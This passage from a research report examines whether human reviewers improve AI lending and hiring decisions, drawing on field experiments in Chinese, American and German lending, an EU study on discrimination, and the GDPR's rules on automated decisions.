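When borrowers pay late, the company's collectors visit them, may contact their relatives and business partners to shame them into paying, and finally sue. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company nearly always recovers at least the principal. A larger loan therefore almost always brings more profit, even if the borrower struggles to repay it. Differences in loan size alone account for 37 percent of the variation in the officers' contributions. Some of the officers' contribution may come from lending more, which the company could also have done by raising the AI's limits.

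The data include no rejected applications, because privacy law bars the company from keeping them. Chen and colleagues consider this harmless, since officers and the AI mostly agreed on those cases. Liu accepts this for the average contribution but not for the effect of soft information. An officer who writes about a supportive family is usually justifying an approval, and the data leave out applicants with supportive families whom officers refused. Liu suggests counting the loans that the AI approved and officers refused. If they are under 5 percent, the problem is minor, but at 20 or 30 percent the comparisons would need much stronger caveats. Without the rejected applications, nobody can calculate how many of the AI's wrong approvals the officers caught.

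### Car loans: machines in place of underwriters

In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced automated underwriting and randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to the machine or a human underwriter. This allowed a more direct comparison of the two. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

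Human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent of the amount invested, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 points higher, but borrowers defaulted on them 1.6 points less often, in a market where about 23 percent of loans defaulted. Jansen and colleagues estimated part of the profit because many loans were still running. But the gap was almost the same, at 2.5 points, among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the study period.

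Incentives explain part of the gap. When a loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so a higher rate made it harder to win the contract. According to Indarte (2021), a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters earned about $41 per contract plus a quarterly bonus based on how their loans performed. They made unusually many loans to risky borrowers just below the 125 percent line. Just below that line, the machine's loans had a default rate 8 points lower after three years, and its lead in profit grew to 7.5 points. Like the officers in Zhejiang, these underwriters made worse decisions when they had a reason to want the loan approved.

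The rest of the gap may exist because some cases are harder than others. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2025), people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the machine on risky and complex ones. This raises doubts about the common plan of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to a person. However, Indarte points out that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, in which case the cause would again be incentives rather than ability.

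The machine was fairly simple. Jansen and colleagues explain in their appendix that it put the borrower's details into a regression equation, while the underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better formula, which the lender could also have given to its staff. The experiment compared the machine alone with people alone, so it didn't measure what a person would have added by reviewing the machine's decisions.

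Indarte doubts that the result would carry over to small-business loans, where soft information matters more, but an older study suggests it might. Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022) compared a machine-learning rule with loan officers at another Chinese small-business lender, using more than 30,000 loans from 2011 to 2015. The rule did better, even though the officers could make phone calls to gather soft information. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the officers used fewer facts and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

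The advantage of automated decisions may also depend on the economy staying stable. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied about 180,000 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, comparing borrowers just above and just below credit scores at which automated decisions became more common. Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting led to similar default rates. After it began, automated loans were 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years. This estimate is implausibly large given an average default rate of 1.4 percent, and it applies only to the few borrowers near the cut-offs whose scores determined whether a person or a machine decided, so its direction is more credible than its size. Human underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller and shorter loans. Lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more applications to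 people, because their underwriters had little spare time and hiring was slow.

### Giving lenders more discretion

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested an arrangement closer to the one in Zhejiang. Their 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received a slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use it if they had information about the customer that the model lacked.

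Sutherland (2020) notes in *Technology Is Changing Lending* that suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. After the slider arrived, the suppliers that had it increased their departures from the model by 18 percent more than the others did. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13 percent more among their customers than among the other suppliers' customers.

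This gain is easier to interpret than the one in Zhejiang, because suppliers with the slider can't have looked better just by making bigger loans. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, and trade credit carries no interest. But two months is a short time to judge credit decisions.

The improvement came only from private firms without social media accounts. Extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms on social media, presumably because the model already had enough information about them. Costello and colleagues hadn't registered these subgroups in advance, which makes the pattern less certain, but it fits the value of soft information in Zhejiang. It also suggests that human judgment adds less as models gain access to more data, and this model dates from 2017.

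Discretion made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But suppliers with the slider also saw a 68 percent larger increase in orders, so some of them may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win business. The model was built only to predict whether customers would pay on time, so an override that looks like a mistake by that standard may have been a sensible choice for the supplier. Costello and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was, because they had order data only for each supplier, not for each customer.

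## Two experiments on whether reviewers correct the AI's errors

We can't tell from the Zhejiang lender's records how many of the AI's mistakes its officers caught. Two research teams have got closer to that number by giving similar cases to reviewers working under different conditions, but their results seem to conflict. Loan evaluators who saw an AI's reasons corrected some of its mistakes, while bankers and recruiters who saw another AI's reasons let it sway some of their choices towards discrimination.

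### Loan evaluators who could see the AI's reasons

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. In the four conditions, evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main factors behind its recommendation. Wang and colleagues compared the joint decisions with those that people or the algorithm made alone.

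The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, although the size of the gain depended on the condition. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that such gains are unusual. The algorithm was already very accurate, as Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, so following it was usually sensible. The gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which an evaluator corrected the algorithm's error.

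Showing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more accurate without making them much more frequent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the algorithm gets 60 of 1,000 applications wrong. Without its reasons, evaluators override it 50 times and are right in 20 of them, which leaves 70 errors, 10 more than if they had never overridden it. With its reasons, they override it 54 times and are right in 36, which leaves 42 errors. The override rate rises only from 5.0 to 5.4 percent, but the detection rate rises from 33 to 60 percent.

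Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call algorithm self-contradiction. When the factors behind a recommendation seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case, evaluators were much more likely to disagree with it, and these overrides were more likely to improve the decision. In the plasterer's case, an AI might give her fall in income as the main reason for refusal but also list in her favour that she paid every bill on time in those months. A reviewer who sees both may wonder how she managed it, check the file and find the note about her wrist.

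The same method would not have helped the laboratory assistant. The AI had no information that her contract was ending, so its reasons can't conflict with that fact.

In this experiment, evaluators also overrode the algorithm more often simply because they judged applications differently, and these overrides did not improve the joint decisions. Thinking differently from a machine, which people often give as a reason for human review, was therefore not enough. Evaluators needed something specific in the case to show them when to disagree.

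Too much disagreement made decisions worse. One likely reason is that evaluators run out of good cases. Suppose an evaluator starts with the clearest contradictions and then moves on to weaker ones:

| Overrides | Share that are right | Errors removed | Errors added | Effect on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 | 18 fewer |
| Next 30 | 50% | 15 | 15 | No change |
| Next 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 | 24 more |

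After 100 overrides, this evaluator has left six more errors than the algorithm would have made alone. If a manager sets a minimum override rate to prove that reviewers are paying attention, the reviewers could end up with the results in the last row.

According to Lu, the joint decisions also reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing wrong approvals. He adds that evaluators did not become more lenient in general, and that the gains came from corrections in the conflicting cases. Extra lending is therefore less likely to explain the gain than it was in Zhejiang.

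Even a small rise in wrong approvals could matter, though, because a default usually costs a lender much more than a lost customer. If a lender earns €100 on a good loan and loses €600 on a bad one, it has to approve six good borrowers it would otherwise have rejected to make up for one extra default. Wrong rejections are also hard to count. To find them, a lender can lend to some refused applicants anyway or, less reliably, estimate from similar borrowers whether they would have repaid.

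A field experiment like this can't show whether evaluators would still notice contradictions after years of mostly correct recommendations, or under approval targets like those in Zhejiang.

### Large files and explanations

Two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang, examined why explanations sometimes help and sometimes don't. *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) reports their two-stage field experiment with a large microloan company in China (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Better together*). Some evaluators saw 12 facts that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Others saw about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited cinemas, malls or hospitals.

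Lu and Zhang started from the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and habitual, the other slow and deliberate. They expected a complicated file and an explained recommendation to encourage the slow kind. The W. P. Carey School of Business, where Lu works, gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company before it used AI | Not stated | 12.8% |
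| Evaluators alone | About 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its explanations | About 70 facts | 3.1% |

Evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both the large file and the explanations. With just 12 facts, an explained recommendation lowered the default rate by about 2.5 points compared with evaluators working alone, but a lender could have achieved the same reduction by letting the AI decide.

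Lu and Zhang found that evaluators who had both an explanation from the AI and a large file began to rethink cases. These evaluators connected the factors in the AI's explanation with previously unnoticed factors that could correct its mistake. A large file gives reviewers more information to check the explanation against. If the AI's reason is low income and the file has only 12 entries, reviewers may find nothing else in the file that helps them check that reason.

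The AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which put women at a disadvantage because men are more likely to play. The gender gap narrowed when evaluators saw the explanations alongside the large file, but better judgment may not be the only cause. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of beliefs about their creditworthiness. If the evaluators in Lu and Zhang's experiment had the same leaning, it would have offset some of the AI's bias even in cases they had not considered carefully.

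The default rates also need some caution because they cover only the loans that a company makes. A lender can lower its rate by refusing more people. Suppose an AI approves 600 applicants and 5.2 percent of them, about 31 people, would default. If evaluators refuse 100 applicants, including half of those who would default, the rate falls to 3.1 percent, but about 84 people who would have repaid get no loan. Lu and Zhang also found that predictions became more accurate, so greater strictness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

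The two experiments share two authors and vary the same conditions, so they are not fully independent evidence. A European lender would also struggle to reproduce the large file because it includes a record of hospital visits, which is close to the health data that EU consumer credit rules exclude.

### A "fair" AI and a "generic" one

A model can predict repayment well and still discriminate, and a reviewer who is good at spotting bad predictions may miss this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reports an experiment that tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

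The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In a task that stood in for a job, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 right on average. In a second task, which stood in for a loan, they learned that they might receive 100 points, worth €4.30, which an investment would turn into 300. They then decided how many points they would give back to the lender, choosing 108 on average. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant would perform.

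The researchers trained two kinds of AI on these data. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used the same information without gender and nationality, and was less accurate, at just under 85 percent compared with over 91 percent for the generic AI.

"Fair" here means only that the model leaves out sensitive characteristics. If women in the data earn less than men, a model that uses income can still put women at a disadvantage even if it doesn't use gender. At a workshop on the results, outside experts questioned whether leaving out sensitive characteristics guarantees fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues had first tried adjusting the weight of each person in the training data, but could not get this method to protect gender and nationality at the same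 time.

In the summer of 2023, the professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Bankers chose whom to lend to, and human resources staff ("recruiters") chose whom to hire. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. All saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with an AI also saw plus or minus signs beside these entries and an overall grade for each applicant. On the generic AI's screen, for example, "male" might have two pluses and "female" two minuses.

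Participants with the generic AI learned from the instructions that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Those with the fair AI learned that its design minimised the effect of both. Every participant also had a reason to choose well, because the bonus depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

### How much the AI influenced the participants

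In an early summary in *Fair decision-making* (2024), the EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre team that ran the study, wrote that participants had "largely ignored AI advice". The final report by Gaudeul and colleagues is more precise. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues had given the same figure for AI advice in general in an early conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*.

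Since there were only two applicants to choose from, someone who tossed a coin would have agreed with the AI 50 percent of the time. The AI's strongest recommendations had about as much influence as if participants had followed one in ten without question and tossed a coin for the rest, which would produce the observed 55 percent agreement (0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55).

"Largely ignored" is therefore a reasonable description of how little weight participants gave the AI, but the AI did have some effect. Gaudeul and colleagues found that, after allowing for the applicants' characteristics, a better grade from the AI made participants more likely to choose an applicant. The effect was about as large for the generic AI as for the fair one, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that participants would follow the fair one more.

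In the full conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab's later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), instead emphasises that people were just as likely to follow either AI, which a reader could take to mean that they accepted whatever the AI proposed.

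Participants would have earned more by following the AI:

| AI on the screen | Points repaid to bankers: own choices | If they had followed the AI | Sums by recruiters' hires: own choices | If they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | – | 59 | – |
| Fair | 107 | 115 | 60 | 61 |
| Generic | 110 | 120 | 60 | 65 |

Without an AI, the professionals did no better than random selection, and having an AI did not help them. The stakes were low, since ten extra points were worth only 43 cents. The AI's advantage may also be overstated, because Gaudeul and colleagues had no separate group of applicants for testing the finished models.

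The lack of improvement fits what Lu and Zhang found. Participants saw an explanation for every grade, but they had only six facts about each applicant, half as many as in the smaller of the two loan files. They couldn't call the applicant or open a document. Banking experience probably helped little as well, because the loan task measured how generous a stranger would be with a small windfall, which has little to do with whether someone could keep up the instalments after losing a job. The experiment therefore can't show what these professionals would do with a full credit file. It also can't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone who had an AI saw them.

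### The results for gender and nationality

Without an AI, participants tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians when the applicants were otherwise similar. These preferences came from the recruiters; the bankers showed no significant bias by gender or nationality.

The advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their detailed results that the generic AI reduced the disadvantage men had faced, but in their summary they write that it introduced a bias against women. The reversal was clearest among male participants, who favoured women when choosing alone and men when they had the generic AI.

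The discriminatory AI favoured men and the participants favoured women, so the two biases partly cancelled out and the numbers of men and women chosen were more balanced. Someone who looked only at those totals could have wrongly concluded that the AI made the selection fairer. The more balanced total did not help a woman who lost a place because of the minus signs beside her gender. Opposing biases could also explain the narrower gender gap in Lu and Zhang's experiment.

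The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when choosing alone, so an AI can introduce a bias that its reviewers didn't have. The fair AI left the German participants' bias against Italians unchanged. Gaudeul and colleagues had removed nationality from the model, but participants could still see it on their screens.

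Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicants they preferred. Those who said they preferred women or Italians chose more of them, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The evidence is mixed for Gaudeul and colleagues' conclusion that people readily accepted advice that matched their own biases. The generic AI's bias toward male applicants affected male participants more than female ones, but its bias toward German applicants changed Italian participants' choices more than German participants' choices.

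The experiment also tested Khan's argument that even an unbiased AI can make discrimination worse, because more accurate measurements can let biased employers apply their bias more consistently. Suppose a woman's work would rate 7 and a man's 6, and an employer hires the man unless the woman is at least two points better. An accurate AI shows the employer that the gap is only one point, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

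Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this, since participants' preferences had no more influence when they had an AI's grades than when they didn't. But the participants gave those grades so little weight that the AI could hardly have made their judgments more accurate. Khan's argument could still apply to reviewers who pay more attention to a good model.

After making their choices, participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the instructions had told them which one discriminated. Participants who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others. A bank that asks its reviewers whether they rely too much on its model would probably learn little from their answers.

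### What the interviews added

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each, and seven later joined group discussions. Interviewees generally put their employer's instructions ahead of their own doubts. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it was part of the company's strategy. One German interviewee said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most interviewees did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination by AI.

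One Italian finance professional, thinking aloud about two applicants, assumed that pay and working conditions were somewhat better in Germany and that the German might therefore have a better-paid job. The professional credited the applicant with an advantage because of his nationality, although the reasoning was not hostile and the assumption may be true on average. Participants in the main experiment did not need to guess like this, because income was usually listed separately.

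Interviewees also believed they were better than the AI at judging personal qualities and at seeing how different facts fit together. They thought the AI just added up separate characteristics. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that their display encouraged this mistake. The models could take combinations of characteristics into account, but the software that produced the explanations reduced each prediction to a list of separate pluses and minuses. A clear explanation can give a false picture of how a model works. That complicates the advice to look for contradictions, because an apparent contradiction may come from the simplified explanation rather than from a mistake by the model.

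The interviewees asked for guidance on when to override the AI, more information about applicants, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Lenders can give that feedback only slowly.

These accounts describe how a few volunteers think about their work, but they can't explain the choices of all 1,411 participants. Nobody in the experiment was working for an employer whose instructions or profits were at stake, so loyalty to a company can't have caused the results, though it may be a serious obstacle in a real bank.

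### Why discrimination is hard to see in a single file

A reviewer can notice that the plasterer's punctual payments don't fit the AI's description of a borrower in trouble. But when a lender chooses a man over a woman with a similar record, both files can look normal. Participants with the generic AI could see the marks for gender, but they couldn't easily tell whether these had decided the grade, because the man might also have been younger or better paid and might have been chosen anyway.

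A lender can check this for a single applicant by changing the gender in the record and running the model again. If the recommendation changes, gender made the difference. But the test finds only the direct use of gender. It would have missed the problem with online gaming, because changing "female" to "male" doesn't change the spending on gaming cards. That spending looks ordinary in one customer's file, so the disadvantage for women becomes visible only when someone compares many men with many women.

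Twelve choices are far too few for that. An unbiased reviewer who sees 12 pairs, each with an equally good man and woman, will still pick seven or more men 39 percent of the time. A biased reviewer who picks men in 55 percent of such pairs would have to judge about 400 pairs before that share fell outside the range that chance produces 95 times in 100. Real applicants are rarely so evenly matched, so a bank would need many more cases. Reviewers cannot keep such a tally in mind while working through a queue of files.

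Reviewers also tend to look more closely when a recommendation surprises them. If an AI and its reviewer both underrate Italians, a low grade for an Italian applicant will seem about right, and the reviewer will have no reason to examine it. A reviewer with the opposite bias will override the AI more often, but may do so for Italians who really are bad risks. A second reviewer from the same organisation may well share the first reviewer's preferences.

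Financial incentives can discourage reviewers from correcting an AI that discriminates. In the loan experiments, evaluators who saved a creditworthy applicant from rejection helped both the company and the customer, as did those who gave less weight to gaming and approved a woman who would repay. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, applicants recommended by the generic AI repaid more than those recommended by the fair one, so participants who wanted a larger bonus had a reason to follow the AI that discriminated. Explanations can help reviewers find bad predictions, but they don't give reviewers a reason to reject a profitable recommendation that treats a group unfairly.

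To prevent discrimination, a lender therefore has to compare results across many decisions, and it should include the reviewers' final decisions as well as the AI's recommendations. The German participants remained biased against Italians even when they had the fair AI, and testing the model alone would not have revealed this.

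## A savings bank: what customers make of advice a banker has checked

Customers may treat an AI's advice differently once they hear that a person has checked it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks. In 2021 the bank was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans, with advice from either an AI or a banker who uses one. The customers in the study were therefore investors rather than borrowers, and like a lender they had to judge whether a stranger would repay.

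### What the bankers changed

Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.06 million loans from a peer-to-peer platform, where private investors fund loans to individuals. The network predicted defaults from seven facts, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation, and was right for about 73 percent of new loans.

In the first stage, 27 bankers each judged ten old loans whose outcomes the researchers knew. The bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI and couldn't talk to the borrower, so they had no soft information. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-step scale and recommended whether to invest. Then they saw the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation, and judged the loan again. Correct recommendations could earn them €10 each.

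The bankers' ratings were on average 1.4 steps from the AI's at first and 0.9 steps afterwards, which closed about a third of the gap. Their recommendations matched the AI's on 59 percent of loans at first and on 70 percent in the end.

These differences did not measurably improve the advice. The gap in accuracy was about three percentage points, apparently in the AI's favour, and was not statistically significant. If an AI is right about 70 loans in 100, and bankers disagree with it on 30 without changing the overall accuracy, they must correct 15 mistakes and make 15 new ones. The bankers' review passes the removal test without measurably improving accuracy, whereas the loan officers in Zhejiang, who could question applicants, seem to have added a little value.

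### What the customers did

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers at two of the bank's branches, and 130 gave usable answers. For each of ten loans, customers decided whether to invest €100 that the researchers provided. They then received advice on the same loans and decided again. Twenty participants later received the payoff from one of their decisions.

The researchers assigned customers at random to three groups, telling 45 that the advice came from an AI, 42 that it came from a bank manager working with an AI, and 43 that it came from a bank manager. The last group also got the bankers' AI-assisted advice but wasn't told about the AI. No customer met the manager or learned a name. For each loan, Yang and colleagues used the most common judgment among the 27 bankers, so the "manager" was a composite.

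On four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, which allows a fair comparison:

| Stated source | Choices matching the advice, before customers saw it | After customers saw it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Banker working with an AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

Customers who heard that a banker was involved moved, on balance, towards the AI's advice, while those who heard only from the AI did not.

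After adjusting for customers' first choices, age and attitude to risk, Yang and colleagues estimate that mentioning the banker raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. With so few customers, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5 to 24.5 points. The calculation includes all ten loans but gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline. On the six loans where the advice differed, only one group saw each version, so those loans can't be used to measure the effect of mentioning the banker. The estimate therefore depends on the four loans where both groups saw the same advice.

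The effect was 21.3 points for loans the adviser rated as riskier and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points for safer ones. Yang and colleagues think customers rely more on a person when they are uncertain. But among the loans with identical advice, the adviser warned against the two riskier ones and recommended the two safer ones. Customers may simply take a warning more seriously when it comes from a banker.

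### What the advice was worth

Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 44.9 percent higher when customers heard about the banker. They analysed the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so the figure is not a 44.9 percent rise in euros. An effect of that size corresponds to roughly eight fewer total losses per 100 choices, worth about €8 per choice.

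This estimate also depends on the four loans with identical advice, and on all four the advice was correct. Following it was bound to pay. The AI and the bankers were each wrong about three of the ten loans:

| Loan | €100 invested became | AI's advice | Bankers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14,000 to a self-employed borrower | €231 | Don't invest | Don't invest |
| €12,000 to a care worker | €0 | Invest | Invest |
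| €5,000 to a care worker | €173 | Invest | Don't invest |
| €30,000 to an engineer | €210 | Don't invest | Invest |

By the study's payoff formula, a customer who followed all the bankers' advice would have averaged €111 per loan, and one who followed all the AI's advice would have averaged €107. Customers' own choices before any advice averaged €115. Ten loans are far too few to show that the advice was harmful, since a single extra default could have reversed the result. But they also don't show that customers in general gained from relying on it more.

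### Reassurance or belief in better advice

Customers who heard about the bank manager were also told that the manager's commission gave no incentive to mislead them. The description of the AI included no such assurance, so the statement about pay may explain part of the effect.

In 2024 Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 87 German-speaking participants. Everyone got the same advice on the same ten loans, with descriptions of similar length, and learned that it was right about 70 percent of the time. Final choices matched the advice in 71 percent of cases with a banker and 65 percent without. The adjusted difference was 7.1 points, less than half the estimate from the branches, but chance could explain the gap between the two estimates.

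Before they learned who was advising them, participants guessed that an AI would be right 69 percent of the time, a banker 65 percent, and a banker with an AI 76 percent. Controlling for the guesses about the AI and the banker with an AI hardly changed the effect. Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content participants felt about relying on the adviser, explained it better. This trust accounted for about 4 points of extra agreement among participants who were less sure of their own choices, but made no significant difference among the more confident.

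The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Across all participants, controlling for emotional trust reduced the effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Participants also rated their trust after choosing, so following the advice may have made them feel more comfortable with it. The experiment gave both advisers the same 70 percent accuracy, which discouraged participants from believing that the banker's involvement improved the advice. But customers in the branches read that the manager could combine experience with the AI's information to give a more accurate assessment, and some may have believed it. Still, the online result suggests that a banker's involvement can increase reliance even when people have no reason to think it improves the advice.

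### From good advice to bad

If a banker's involvement reassures customers whatever the quality of the advice, a nominal review could make them more likely to follow bad advice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of an imaginary hospital where a doctor's approval makes patients trust an AI's diagnoses more without making the diagnoses more accurate. The EDPS warns that people affected by automated decisions may wrongly assume that human operators will catch any errors. According to Green (2022), who studied government algorithms, policies that require human oversight create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

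The bankers in Yang and colleagues' study judged every loan and often disagreed with the AI, so the study did not test review in name only. The comparison in the branches covers only correct advice.

In their online experiment, all participants saw the same three wrong recommendations, which were among the six riskier loans. The banker's involvement raised agreement on those six loans by 8.9 points. On the four safer loans, where all the advice was right, it raised agreement by only 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant. If the banker had not changed how often people followed the wrong recommendations, agreement with the three correct ones in the riskier group would have had to rise by about 18 points. It is more likely that people also followed some of the bad advice more often, but Yang and colleagues don't report those loans separately.

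A more direct test comes from outside finance. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people in the United States rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice merely because it is traditional. The researchers varied only what they told participants about the author:

| Stated author | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
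|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label. Participants who believed a person had written the comments, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less carefully. This supports the worry about bad advice, although judging a stranger's comment is very different from deciding what to do with one's own money.

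*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) tested something closer to a nominal review. In the study, 285 American adults saw advice on financial problems, sometimes with a false label. They rated AI-style advice as higher in quality and better suited to the person's situation when it was labelled as a financial planner's than when it had no label. The text was the same, so the label added only the appearance of expertise. But false labels did not significantly increase their trust in this advice or their intention to follow it.

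The style of the advice mattered more. Even without labels, participants preferred advice written the way a financial planner would write it, when the facts and recommendation were the same. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a longer report on the same experiment, Kapadia and colleagues found that expert labels mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. A bank could therefore gain some of a banker's credibility by changing how its AI writes, without involving a person.

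### Evidence that a person's involvement may not help

Medical studies have found less favourable views of professionals who work with AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical advice to 2,280 people across two studies. Participants considered the advice less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when it was attributed to a physician working with an AI rather than a physician alone. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults also rated physicians as less competent and less trustworthy if they used AI, even for administrative work.

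These studies test the effect of adding AI to a person, whereas the main result from the savings bank concerns adding a person to an AI, so they don't directly contradict it. Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding AI to a banker. Customers followed the banker working with an AI 5.4 points less often than the banker alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the medical results.

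The content of advice can also matter more than its source. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found a nurse more credible than an AI, but whether the advice matched their expectations mattered more. A banker's approval may therefore add little credibility to advice that sounds wrong to the customer. The laboratory assistant's kitchen loan is more worrying, because she could afford the instalment on her current salary and the recommendation would have sounded right to her.

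Bad experiences might eventually correct misplaced trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), trust depended more on the adviser's performance than on how the AI supported the adviser. People mainly held the human adviser responsible, even when the AI visibly caught and corrected errors. But customers can only react to mistakes they notice, and loans like those in the savings bank experiment run for three to five years.

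### The case for mentioning the banker

Yang and colleagues interpret their results more favourably. They argue that customers often ignore useful advice from an AI, and that a banker who has the final say can overcome this reluctance. The banker would then benefit customers without making the advice more accurate, which might justify the banker's cost.

Whether this works depends on how often the advice is right in the cases where customers would otherwise have gone against it. Suppose that mentioning a banker leads customers to change 20 choices to match the advice. They can only invest or not invest, so every change either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the advice is right in 70 percent of these cases, customers correct 14 mistakes and make six. If it is right in 40 percent, they correct eight and make 12. Yang and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend that firms keep monitoring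 the quality of the advice.

The benefit may also have shrunk since 2021, when few customers had talked to a capable AI. The model in the experiment could rate a loan but couldn't explain its reasons or answer a question. Customers who now discuss their finances with an AI every week may need less reassurance from a banker. But an assistant that talks fluently may also make bad advice more convincing, with or without a banker. An experiment at two branches, with an older kind of model and small stakes, can't show which effect matters more.

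### How to describe the review

A bank may be able to limit unwarranted trust by changing how it describes its advice. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the label "human with AI assistance" made faulty comments more credible, but "AI with human assistance" hardly did. Participants took the first to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and the second to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. The savings bank's customers read a description of the first kind, which stressed that the manager always made the final recommendation. If the review is only nominal, even the second description would overstate the human's role.

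Telling customers what the reviewer did would be more accurate. The laboratory assistant's bank could write: "Our AI recommended this loan. An employee checked the figures, but we have not asked whether you expect your income to change." This might prompt her to mention that her contract ends in seven months, though nobody seems to have tested such a message on bank customers.

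## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score counts as the decision

In the EU, whether a credit decision is legal can depend on the human role in making it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's introduction cites the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

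Article 22 is worded as a right, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the EU treats it as a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone complains. A company may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same three safeguards and also require companies to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. In all these cases, the company must tell people that it automates the decision and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

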